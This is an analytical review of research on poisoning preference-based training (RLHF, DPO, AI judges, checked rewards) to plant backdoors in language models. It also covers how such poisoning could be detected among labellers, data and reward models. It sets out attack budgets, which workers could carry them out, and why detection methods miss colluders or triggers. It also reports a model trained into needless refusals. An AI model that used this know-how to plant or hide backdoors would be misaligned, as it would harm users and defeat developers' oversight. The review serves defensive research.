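Other backdoors survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models from scratch on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, so that a model working as an agent on a user's computer would run the attacker's script whenever a trigger appeared. They then put the models through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. With the more effective of two types of trigger, the attack's success rate on the 4B model was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after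 DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. An attack counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contained the malicious command, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. With the other type of trigger, the rate fell only from 13.1% to 10.5%.

The likely reason for the difference is that clean training removes behaviour it penalises. Harmlessness labels penalise complying with harmful requests, so training on them weakens a backdoor that causes such compliance, even if the trigger never appears. Hu and colleagues' DPO also used harmlessness labels, but their backdoor had little to do with the choices in that data. Their reinforcement learning rewarded correct shell commands on ordinary tasks. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the malicious command, so training could rarely penalise it.

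In Lai and colleagues' experiments, the planted behaviour earned more reward than the alternatives, and 600 steps of clean reinforcement learning amplified it. When they planted the behaviour with a lower poisoning rate, the same training did not amplify it, despite the favourable reward. They expect training to suppress behaviours that reduce the reward and not to amplify those unrelated to it.

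### DPO and longer pipelines

DPO avoids the sampling obstacle because the preference pair already contains the harmful answer, so the policy doesn't have to generate it. In the June 2026 experiments on the 1.7B model, with no help from fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate after DPO was 92.8% when 1.5% of the preference pairs were poisoned and 100% when 2% were. The same model had resisted every attack through PPO, so it was not simply too small to learn the backdoor.

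DPO on clean data, like PPO on clean data, removed a backdoor planted in fine-tuning, even with 4% of the refusals poisoned. The attack needed less poisoned preference data when both stages were poisoned. With 0.5% of the refusals poisoned, poisoning 1% of the preference pairs was enough for the attack to succeed completely.

The researchers add the two percentages together and treat them as a single budget, which is misleading because they are shares of different datasets. Half a percent of the refusals is about 22 examples, while 1% of the preference pairs is about 425. The combined attack therefore used roughly 447 examples, compared with 638 for the DPO attack at 1.5%. The researchers also note that a supposedly larger budget, 2% of the refusals and 0.5% of the pairs, achieved only 60.8%. But that attack was smaller, at about 302 examples, because it used fewer preference pairs.

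Some developers use DPO and then reinforcement learning. The researchers tested this sequence on Llama-3 8B and Qwen3-8B with 5% of the reward model's data poisoned throughout:

- Poisoned fine-tuning followed by clean DPO failed. DPO had largely suppressed the backdoor, and the corrupted reward model could not bring it back.
- Clean fine-tuning followed by poisoned DPO produced a backdoor that lasted through PPO.
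- Poisoning both fine-tuning and DPO also produced a strong backdoor.

The failure casts doubt on the researchers' interpretation that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. They base this on runs in which the preference data was also poisoned and the backdoor appeared. But in those runs the poisoned preferences preserved the backdoor from the start, so it had never been deactivated. When clean DPO came in between, the backdoor did not return.

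The successful sequence that began with clean fine-tuning is particularly relevant to labellers because DPO and reward models both learn from preference pairs. If a developer uses the same pairs for both, a group that only chooses between answers could poison two consecutive stages with the same labels.

### Why the published results seem to disagree

Baumgärtner and colleagues succeeded in 18 of 24 attempts with 1–5% of the preference data poisoned, and Wang and colleagues changed a model's style by flipping labels alone. Neither result fits a simple rule that reinforcement learning filters out small amounts of poison. Differences between the experiments explain much of the conflict in the results.

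| Experiment | What the attacker poisoned | Where the trigger was | How common the behaviour was before reinforcement learning | How success was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Fine-tuning data and preference pairs | Prompt | Unknown | Clean reward model's score for one answer per prompt | Backdoor from 5% |
| June 2026, PPO | Preference pairs only | Prompt | Probably very rare | Share of harmful requests that the model complied with | Almost none at 5% |
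| June 2026, PPO | Fine-tuning data and preference pairs | Prompt | Over 90% with the trigger | Same | Strong in larger models |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Fine-tuning data and preference pairs | Answer | Above 5.3% in half the attempts | Share of prompts whose top answer out of 32 mentioned the target | 18 of 24 succeeded |
| Wang and colleagues, exclamation marks | Preference pairs only | Answer | 1.7% | Share of answers | 76% with 5% of labels flipped |

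The policy gets far more chances to learn the backdoor when the trigger is in the answer rather than the prompt. Baumgärtner and colleagues' policy could mention Coca-Cola in reply to any prompt, so it had about 1.4 million opportunities per round on the Anthropic data (32 answers to each of about 44,000 prompts). In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the trigger appeared in about 2,125 prompts per pass at a poisoning rate of 5%.

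The starting rates differ because harmlessness training is meant to make compliance with harmful requests rare, while nobody trains a model to avoid brand names or exclamation marks. Baumgärtner and colleagues inferred that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need the clean policy to produce the target in more than 5.3% of its answers. Wang and colleagues' result suggests that this threshold is too high. They fine-tuned their model on clean instructions, so flipped labels were the only poison, and the exclamation marks still spread from a starting rate of 1.7%.

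How success is measured also affects which attacks appear to work. Counting only the best of 32 answers can overstate an attack's effect on users. Rando and Tramèr examined only the policy's most likely answer to each prompt, so they could have missed a backdoor that appeared in one answer out of twenty.

This leaves a disagreement about whether poisoning the reward model alone can plant a harmful backdoor. Rando and Tramèr's published PPO results agree with the June 2026 results if they are compared with the combined attack, since both stages contained poisoned data. Their remark that clean fine-tuning data makes no difference is harder to reconcile with the June 2026 results. Their policies may have written harmful answers more often to begin with, because they had learned from the answers in Anthropic's dataset and not from thousands of explicit refusals. The two teams also used different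 models and training settings, and nobody appears to have tested which difference matters.

The two studies also got different results from fine-tuning. Rando and Tramèr found that it planted no general backdoor, while the June 2026 researchers reached a success rate above 90% with 90 examples. The June 2026 examples contained complete harmful answers, and the test requests came from the same dataset as the poisoned ones. Rando and Tramèr had only swapped the chosen and rejected answers in existing pairs, where the rejected answer may be just slightly worse than the chosen one. The backdoor may therefore need PPO to generalise from weak examples but not from explicit ones.

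### Robust training or incomplete tests?

Rando and Tramèr interpret their results as evidence that RLHF is "surprisingly robust", and they think a poisoning rate of 5% is probably impractical. They suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it already copes with labellers who often disagree. That explanation is doubtful, because the reward model is the part that learns from the labels, and a poisoning rate of 0.5% was enough to corrupt it. The resistance appeared later, during policy training, when the policy had to find the rewarded behaviour on its own.

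Poisoning 5% of the pairs is sometimes practical. By the earlier estimates, two to eight labellers could supply that share of a set of 42,500 pairs, but needing 5% would be a serious barrier in a set of a million.

The June 2026 researchers conclude the opposite, that testing one stage at a time systematically understates the danger. Their results support this for an attacker who can reach fine-tuning as well as preference data. Labellers who only choose between answers can have this access, because developers often use the chosen answers as fine-tuning examples too. Baumgärtner and colleagues call this common, and Rando and Tramèr did it for simplicity. When developers do this, a single dishonest choice puts the same trigger and harmful answer into both the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data.

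The case that RLHF is robust to a backdoor is fairly good when the group's labels reach only the reward model, the trigger is a secret word in the prompt, and the policy almost never shows the behaviour otherwise. It is much weaker when the developer reuses the labels in other stages, or when the attacker wants something that ordinary answers sometimes contain. A small group of labellers is more likely to succeed at adding a brand mention or changing the style than at planting a backdoor that disables a model's refusals, though the harm is usually smaller.

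It is unclear how far these conclusions apply to current models. Most of the policies in these experiments had between 0.6 and 13 billion parameters, and the evidence on size is mixed. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between 7B and 13B models, while in the June 2026 experiments only the smallest model resisted the combined attack. Hu and colleagues' more effective trigger had a final success rate of 13% in a 0.6B model, 52% at 1.7B and 93% at 4B. Failed attacks on small models are therefore weak evidence that large ones are safe.

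The length of training matters too, because an experiment that stops early can record a failure when the backdoor would have appeared later. In one of Lai and colleagues' runs, the measured rate of the planted behaviour stayed at 0% for the first 144 steps of reinforcement learning and was close to 100% by step 300.

The preference data is also old. Rando and Tramèr and the June 2026 researchers all used comparisons of other models' answers that Anthropic had published in 2022. Rando and Tramèr caution that an attack might develop differently in a project that collects labels as it trains. Labellers there would compare answers from the developer's own recent models. If those models reliably refuse harmful requests, the sampling obstacle will already apply during labelling.

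## Does replacing the reward model or the human labels remove the danger?

A policy trained against a reward model has to find the attacker's behaviour on its own, which gives the developer some accidental protection. Many developers no longer train this way. Some use DPO instead of a reward model, and others replace human labellers with an AI judge or an automatic check.

### Training directly on preference pairs

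DPO avoids the sampling obstacle because each preference pair already contains the attacker's answer. This probably explains why the attack worked with DPO on the small model where it had failed with PPO in the June 2026 experiments.

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues used DPO to train three models of about 7 billion parameters on the same 42,500 harmlessness pairs as Rando and Tramèr, poisoned in the same way. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for Llama 2 after five passes through the data.

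| Poisoning rate | Pairs poisoned at random | Pairs selected with a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Random poisoning had little effect below 4%, so in this experiment DPO was no easier to poison than PPO. The June 2026 researchers needed to poison only 1.5%, but they used different models, training settings and measures of success, and neither study shows which of these differences explains the lower figure.

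Ordinary labellers could not reproduce the more striking result at 0.5%, because the attacker first trained a clean model on the whole dataset to find the most influential pairs. Those pairs also varied by model. The top 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, and Llama 2's had almost no overlap with either. After two passes instead of five, the rating at 0.5% was only 2.09.

Without a trigger, the attack needed far more data. Flipping a selected 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random, which removes all preference information from the labels.

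### The same attack on 22 models

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran DPO attacks on 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters, leaving the fine-tuning data clean. In one attack, they poisoned 3% of Anthropic's preference pairs. They added an everyday sentence to each poisoned prompt as a trigger and had an AI model rewrite the chosen answer to mention one of four targets, such as Tesla. On average across the targets, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by 82 percentage points in Qwen1.5-14B and by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9B.

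Larger models were not consistently safer. The average increase was 8 points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 78 in the 14B model and 54 in the 32B model. In Llama 2, it was 67 points in the 7B model and 12 in the 13B model. Results also varied within a single model. For Llama 3 8B, the increase was 86 points for mentions of Trump but only 6 for Tesla, and a different trigger raised the Tesla figure to 97.

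A second attack swapped the answers in 5% of another dataset to damage one quality at a time. With the trigger present, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, while honesty scores fell by at most 12. (Llama 3 8B normally scored about 63 for helpfulness.)

Fu and colleagues found that the logarithm of the target's frequency rose roughly in proportion to the poisoning rate. In their fit for Llama 3 8B with Tesla as the target, each extra percentage point of poison multiplied mentions by about four, from a starting rate of roughly 0.06%. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs would only double that rate, whereas poisoning 5% would bring it to nearly 80%. This seems to contradict their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially.

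They also compared DPO with four related algorithms. One of them, rDPO, is designed to tolerate wrong labels, but it reduced the average damage only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. This may be because it corrects for random errors, while the attacker's errors all push the model in the same direction. The most resistant algorithm, IPO, reduced the damage to 22.7 points, but the attack also changed the IPO-trained model's behaviour more when the trigger was absent.

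The models sometimes learned a broader trigger than the one in the data. In one test, each prompt stated the current year, and Fu and colleagues poisoned only those marked 2024 or 2025. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for earlier years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), though neither year had appeared in training.

### Learning a preference without acting on it

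DPO does not always turn a learned preference into behaviour. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO dataset to make models speak negatively about AI whenever a prompt concerned it. The attack success rate rose from 1% to 30% in Pythia-2.8B but only to 7% in Qwen2.5-7B. Yet after training, both models gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the other answer in about 99% of the poisoned pairs.

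Wu, Hong and colleagues suggest that the cause is DPO's relative objective. Suppose a policy shows a behaviour in one answer out of 10,000. If training makes the behaviour ten times as likely and the alternative in the pair a tenth as likely, the ratio between them rises a hundredfold, but the policy still shows the behaviour in only one answer out of 1,000. With DPO, the policy doesn't have to produce the behaviour during training to learn it, but a low starting rate can still limit the attack. The researchers ran each configuration once, so the gap between the two models may partly be chance.

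### A lower bound on label flips

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) ask how many labels an attacker must flip to make DPO produce a policy of the attacker's choice. They assume a fixed dataset and a "log-linear" policy, which describes each answer by a fixed list of features and learns one weight per feature. An answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of the weighted sum of its features.

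Under these assumptions, flipping a vote changes the gradient, the overall push on the weights, by the same amount at every point in training. In the Bradley-Terry example at the start, changing a vote from A to B shifts the push on the gap between the rewards by 0.27 + 0.73 = 1. These two numbers always add up to 1, so each flip shifts the gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features.

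To make training settle on the attacker's weights, the flips have to cancel the gradient g that the original data produces at those weights. If each answer's feature list has a length of at most 1, a single flip contributes at most 2β. The attack therefore needs at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

flips, where ‖g‖ is the length of g.

An attack needs a roughly fixed share of the labels, rather than a fixed number, as similar honest pairs are added. The loss adds up over all pairs, so ten times as many similar honest pairs make g about ten times as long and raise the minimum number of flipped labels about tenfold. Honest pairs that reveal nothing about the attacker's target, such as those without a secret trigger, do not raise this minimum. Yang and colleagues report that Nika and colleagues had earlier found, in theoretical work, a similar linear growth for attackers who add pairs instead of flipping labels.

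The bound is only a minimum, and sometimes no set of flips will work. Yang and colleagues give conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed, for example when each flip has a small effect and different flips push in different directions. They also note that a lower β weakens each flip. But g depends on β too, and in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments a lower β made the attack more effective.

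In real neural networks, the features change during training, so the effect of a flip varies. The experiments were also small. Yang and colleagues planted 7 flips among 50 pairs, or 10 among 401, and tested whether their algorithms could recover them. The results show that an attacker who sees the whole dataset can sometimes find an efficient set of flips, but they don't show how many flips a real model would require.

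### One judge instead of many labellers

With AI feedback, an attacker has no labellers to bribe at the comparison stage, but no honest labellers can outvote a biased choice either. If one AI judge makes every comparison and always favours the trigger, the trigger share is 100%.

Such a bias could come from people, because developers may train the judge on human preferences. *BadJudge* (2025) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a judge that compares pairs of answers. In the strongest setting, the attack success rate rose from 22.5% to 95%. But the judge's accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell from 79% to 54%, little better than chance, so a routine test would have exposed the backdoor. A judge can also acquire odd preferences without an attack. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that the values of public reward models differ systematically depending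 on the base model they were built from.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge's hidden preference reaches the policy it trains. They made small judges prefer a particular animal, in some cases by fine-tuning them on preferences. The judges then scored lists of numbers or invented words, so the policy never saw the animal's name. In 17 of 48 settings, the policy's preference shifted toward the judge's. The shifts were small (in one example, the relative likelihood of two animals' names changed by about 7%), and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from a different model family than the policy.

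In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found a similar but uneven effect when the judge supplied only preference labels. They subtracted a neutral judge's scores before choosing the pairs, which isolates the bias in a way that ordinary labelling would not.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found much larger effects without an attack or a hidden preference. They trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with an AI judge deciding which answers earned a reward. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. One strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of new questions about former states' capitals that it had known before. It still knew most of the answers,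 because when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance set the 12 verdicts by hand in a grader that was otherwise unchanged. Rejecting all 12 instead of accepting them raised refusals in this category from 5% to 90%. The damage did not show in overall accuracy or overall refusal rates. A majority vote of five judges did no better, because the judges were uncertain about the same things. *Judging the Judges* (2026) likewise warns that combining judges reduces individual biases but not shared ones.

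The twelve verdicts cover only 1.6% of the training questions, but they are not equivalent to 12 human labels because the grader applied each verdict every time the model gave that answer. The model also found "I don't know" easily because it always earned half a point. An attacker who wants a rare behaviour still needs the model to produce it before the grader can reward it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicted which flaw in a judge a policy would exploit first from how often the policy produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. This method identified the correct flaw in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, compared with six for the judge's error rate alone.

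No published experiment appears to follow a small group's labels through the whole chain, from a preference-trained judge to the finished policy.

A more direct attack is to change the judge's written instructions. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) searched for edits to a judge's rubric that preserved its benchmark score but worsened its choices on other data. The judge's accuracy on that other data fell by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. Policies trained with DPO on the judge's labels inherited the change. The search was automated and needed repeated feedback from the judge, so someone who only writes a few rubrics would find this attack harder.

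### When a program checks the answer

Automatic checks give the strongest protection against dishonest labels because their results don't depend on labellers' votes or on anyone's preference for a brand. But the checks cover only part of what a model learns, and an attacker may still be able to corrupt the prompts or an earlier stage of training.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, attacked this kind of training through the prompts alone. They added 200 poisoned prompts to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 mathematics, science or coding tasks. The prompts exploited the unmodified checker so that harmful answers earned more reward than refusals. The attack success rate rose from 9–25% to 61–76% across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When prompts lacked the backdoor trigger, the models were about as safe as those trained on clean tasks and solved about as many problems.

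Lai and colleagues' attack also works with checked rewards. In that attack, clean reinforcement learning amplified a planted habit of calling an outside tool. A version with a trigger was more selective. Claude Haiku 4.5 called the tool on about 73% of held-out prompts with the trigger and about 7% of those without it.

The tool could also change the model's opinions. Lai and colleagues had the tool add a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to its correct answers. Qwen3-8B copied these recommendations during training, and its mentions of the brand on separate questions about printers rose from 7% to 68%, even though it did not call the tool for those questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement. A checker that tests only whether the answer is correct will reward a correct response regardless of what else it contains.

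### Which attacks could a labeller carry out?

Most of these attacks require more than choosing between two answers.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Could a labeller do it? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO backdoor with random pairs (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | Prompts and choices | Yes, if labellers write the prompts |
| DPO backdoor with selected pairs (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | The whole dataset and a similar model | No |
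| Mentions of a target (Fu and colleagues) | Prompts and chosen answers | Only if labellers write prompts and can write or edit answers |
| Negative opinions of AI (Wu, Hong and colleagues) | Both answers in each pair | Only if labellers write or edit answers |
| Biased rubric (Ding and colleagues) | The judge's instructions, with feedback from the judge | No, but a rubric writer might |
| Backdoor under checked rewards (Guo and colleagues) | Training prompts | No, but someone who writes tasks could |
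| Amplified tool use (Lai and colleagues) | Fine-tuning data and an outside server | Not through labels alone |

The developer's choice of method therefore changes which workers pose a risk. At the earlier estimate of 300 pairs per person, poisoning 5% of 42,500 preference pairs would take eight labellers. But one contractor who writes mathematics problems could supply 200 poisoned prompts, which Guo and colleagues found were enough regardless of the size of the training set, so adding more clean tasks might not dilute the attack.

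## Can the poisoned labels or the backdoor be found?

A developer who suspects an attack can examine the labellers, the preference data, the reward model or the finished model. Catching the attack among the labellers would be best, because no model would have learned from their choices yet.

### Checking labellers one at a time

Control questions, which have known "gold" answers, catch labellers who click at random or misunderstand the instructions. But the developer doesn't know the trigger, so the control questions won't contain it, and a compromised labeller who is honest whenever the trigger is absent will answer them as well as an honest one.

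Agreement rates have a similar weakness. Suppose a labeller judges 300 pairs and corrupts the 30 that contain the trigger. Bai and colleagues' own choices matched their crowdworkers' 63% of the time. If a second person agrees with the honest labels at that rate and with 10% of the corrupted ones, the labeller's agreement rate falls from 63% to about 58%. If the second person checks only 30 of the 300 pairs, chance alone typically moves an honest labeller's rate by about nine points, which is more than that drop.

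Asking several people to judge the same pair is more useful than asking one person twice, because the honest labellers see the trigger too and have no reason to respond to it. One disagreement with the other labellers means little, but the developer can look at what a labeller's disagreements have in common. Asking the same person twice could mislead the developer, because a labeller who follows an attacker's rule will give the same answer both times and may look more reliable than honest colleagues.

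### How honest labellers disagree

Honest people often contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied two datasets in which people score material from 0 to 100. In the PRISM dataset, one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges in 683 cases, and in 20% of these the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the PluriHarms dataset, people's scores for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. People who passed attention checks also contradicted themselves, and personal characteristics such as age or politics predicted almost none of the contradictions.

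The inconsistency also leaned in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the labellers rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. An attacker who wants a model to comply with harmful requests would push the labels the same way, so a developer who treated erratic, lenient labels as sabotage would accuse many honest people. (These are scores for single items. Choices between two answers may be steadier.)

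Honest errors might also be correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or repeated exposure to distressing material could shift the preferences of many labellers together. They use a standard survey formula to show what this would do to a large workforce. If labellers work in groups of n and the correlation within a group is ρ, the effective number of independent opinions is the actual number divided by

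1 + (n − 1)ρ.

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 labellers provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference labellers.

The hypothesis suggests a way to tell shared strain from collusion. Labels affected by strain should change with working conditions, for example by drifting during long sessions or shifting across a whole site when the instructions change, whereas a planted preference should appear when the trigger is present. The two would be harder to tell apart if an attacker had recruited everyone at one site.

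### What coordination leaves behind

Two colluding accounts should disagree with the majority on the same pairs more often than two honest ones. When there are only two possible answers, two accounts that both disagree with the majority have chosen the same answer. Checking for collusion this way requires accounts to judge some of the same pairs. In Anthropic's 2022 data, one person judged each pair, so no two accounts could be compared. If five of the project's 143 surveyed workers had judged each of 42,500 pairs, any two accounts would have had about 40 pairs in common.

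Suppose an honest labeller departs from the majority on a quarter of pairs. If the departures are independent, two honest labellers will both depart on an average of 1/16 of the pairs they share, or 2.5 out of 40. The developer could flag any two accounts that both depart on, say, 10 or more. Any particular two honest labellers are very unlikely to reach that number, but 143 accounts can be paired in 10,153 ways, so the developer should still expect about one false alarm.

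Real tasks also differ in difficulty. If honest labellers depart from the majority on 5% of the easy pairs and 45% of the hard ones, and half the pairs are hard, the average is still 25%. But two honest labellers will now both depart from the majority on about 10% of their shared pairs, because they find the same pairs hard. The table shows how this affects the test. Its last column gives the chance of catching two colluders who label honestly except on 10 of their 40 shared pairs, where both follow the attacker and honest labellers outvote them.

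| Joint departures that raise an alarm | False alarms if all pairs are equally hard | False alarms if half the pairs are hard | Chance of catching the colluders if half the pairs are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 | 480 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 61 | 100% |
| 12 | 0.04 | 5 | 83% |
| 14 | under 0.001 | 0.2 | 37% |

A developer who ignored difficulty and set the alarm at 10 would investigate about 61 pairs of innocent accounts. The developer can correct for this by estimating each response pair's difficulty from the other votes and giving less weight to joint departures on hard ones.

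Ten shared triggered pairs is also a generous assumption. If 5% of all pairs contain the trigger and the developer assigns tasks at random, two accounts will share only about two triggered pairs, which is too few to notice. Pooling evidence from a larger group helps only if the developer already has a reason to suspect those accounts, such as a shared device or payment address, because there are more than three trillion ways to choose eight accounts from 143.

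A group that can steer several of its accounts to the same task can outvote the honest labellers. With five votes per pair, three members form a majority, and the honest labellers then look like the outliers. To detect this, the developer would have to notice that the same accounts keep appearing together on the same tasks, or have trusted staff judge some of those pairs again.

Standard methods for estimating labellers' reliability share this blind spot. The best known, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, needs no known answers. It starts from the majority's choices, estimates how often each person errs, gives more weight to the people who seem accurate, and repeats until the estimates settle. In its basic form, it assumes that, given the correct answer, each person errs independently of the others. Colluders break that assumption, and wherever they outnumber honest labellers, their votes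 make one another look more accurate.

### Filtering the preference data

A developer can also ignore who made each choice and look for suspicious pairs. Wu and colleagues tested three defences against their label-flipping attack on a language-model dataset, with only 0.3% of the labels flipped:

- One removed pairs whose text had an unusual numerical representation.
- Another trained a reward model, removed the pairs with the largest loss, and trained again.
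- ALIBI, a method from privacy research, added random noise to the labels and corrected for it statistically.

None of them significantly affected the attack. ALIBI worked better on the comparisons built from Amazon product ratings. With 10% of the labels flipped, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion.

The failures are not surprising. Flipping a label leaves the text unchanged, so a filter that looks for odd text has little to find. Large losses are common among honest labels too. If the reward model disagreed with a quarter of the roughly 30,000 labels, as reward models do on Anthropic's data, about 7,500 honest pairs would look suspicious alongside the 90 or so flipped ones. And once the reward model has learned the attacker's preference, the flipped labels no longer produce large losses. Wu and colleagues even gave the defence that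 removed high-loss pairs an unrealistic advantage by setting the number of pairs to remove at 1.5 times the number the attacker had flipped.

Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that developers could not easily detect their poisoned pairs either, because PaLM 2's answers closely resembled the originals in wording and meaning. They also discarded any answer more than one and a half times as long as the original. But the 2,000 pairs they added to the Anthropic data, out of about 46,000 in total, all mentioned the same target. A search for unusually frequent names would probably have exposed Pfizer, although the developer would still have had to decide whether the mentions were innocent.

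Grouping pairs by the words they contain could also expose a secret trigger word in the prompt. Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model disagreed with about 27% of labels, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. It should therefore disagree with about 57 labels, give or take 6, in a random group of 212 pairs, and with about 155 in the 212 pairs whose labels they had swapped. That is about 15 standard deviations more than in a random group, even though no single label would stand out.

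This is a calculation rather than an experiment, and it requires a reward model that never learned from the poisoned labels. A developer could approximate one by training on everyone's labels except those of the account or contractor being examined. The method also needs a repeated word to search for. Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *GREAT* that backdoors triggered by a broad kind of natural language, instead of a fixed string, largely evaded the defences they tested.

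### Tracing a pair's influence

Influence functions estimate how much each training pair helps or harms a reward model. The developer supplies a small set of trusted comparisons, and the method estimates how the model's loss on that set would change if a given training pair counted slightly more. For a training pair d, the estimate is

influence(d) = −(∇L)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d).

Here ∇ℓ(d) is the direction in which the pair's loss changes fastest as the model's parameters change, and ∇L is the same for the trusted set's loss. H describes the curvature of the loss over all the training data, and its inverse converts a slight change in the pair's weight into a change in the parameters. A positive value means the pair makes the model worse on the trusted set.

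In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers in one experiment, and 4.17% to favour flattering or agreeable answers in another. The method rated a random flipped pair as more suspicious than a random unflipped one about 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Other scoring methods reached about 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

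That isn't accurate enough to identify individual poisoned labels. If the scores of flipped and honest pairs follow bell curves of equal width, an 80% result means a threshold that flags 5% of honest pairs catches about a third of the flipped ones. In a set of 42,500 pairs with 212 flipped, it would flag about 70 flipped pairs and 2,100 honest ones.

The method found real errors in the original data. In a survey, people judged 47 of the 100 pairs it ranked most harmful to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. It also took fairly little computing time. For 100,000 pairs, the preparation took 11 hours on the researchers' equipment, and the influence scores took another minute and a half.

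Its main limitation here is that the trusted set has to test for the suspected bias. To find the length bias, Min and colleagues used comparisons where the better answer was short, and as few as 50 were enough. When they used comparisons from another dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. They didn't test triggers or groups of colluding labellers. A pair that changes the reward model only when a secret word is present should have little effect on trusted comparisons without the word, so the method would probably miss it.

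### Auditing the reward model

Ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor because they lack the trigger, and a test set taken from the same poisoned collection wouldn't reveal it either. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only about 11 of 2,200 test pairs would contain the trigger. Those pairs would also have the attacker's labels, so the test would count a corrupted ranking as correct.

A developer can instead try many candidate words and look for one with an abnormal effect. To find a trigger in the answer, the developer adds each candidate to a range of answers and measures how much the reward rises. To find a trigger in the prompt, the developer adds each candidate to the prompts of trusted pairs and checks whether the ranking of the two answers reverses. In Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack, the trigger lowered the reward model's accuracy from about 73% to 42.5%. On 100 trusted pairs, that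 drop is roughly seven times the usual chance variation, so it would stand out even among tens of thousands of candidates. Testing 30,000 candidates on those pairs would take six million scores, which is a large but feasible job.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, ran a search of this size on ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Their prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, and they had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. There were about 128,000 tokens for the models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

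Christian and colleagues' results suggest that a search for a trigger in the answer would produce many false alarms. The reward models overvalued common tokens and gave low scores to references to some identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training for harmlessness. The rankings also differed sharply between models, even from the same developer, so a word that ranks highly in only one model is weak evidence of an attack. They did not examine models with planted backdoors, so it is unclear how reliably a search would find one. Ordinary biases might matter less for a trigger in the prompt, because both answers follow the same prompt and any general bias towards the word should largely cancel out.

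### The contest to find planted triggers

Poisoning is hardest to detect in the finished model, but that may be all an outside auditor has. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that used models with backdoors planted through poisoned preferences. The organisers trained five copies of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with RLHF, each with a different secret trigger. To make the backdoors strong, they poisoned 25% of the preference data, five times the rate that Rando and Tramèr had needed.

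For each model, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible, as judged by a clean reward model. The organisers gave hints about the form of the triggers. On the private test prompts, the five models' average rewards added up to 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the planted ones. The best of the 12 submissions reached −33.4, the second −29.7 and the third −20.4. The second-placed submission recovered one trigger exactly and missed another by one character.

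The top two entries both exploited the five models' shared origin. A model stores a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and the embeddings of tokens in a frequently repeated trigger should change more than others. By comparing embeddings across the models, the winning team reduced about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender is unlikely to have several copies of a model that differ mainly in their triggers.

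On one model, the winning team found a string that caused more harmful answers than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. Many unpoisoned models have such weaknesses, so finding a string that defeats a model's refusals doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

### Recovering triggers in 2026

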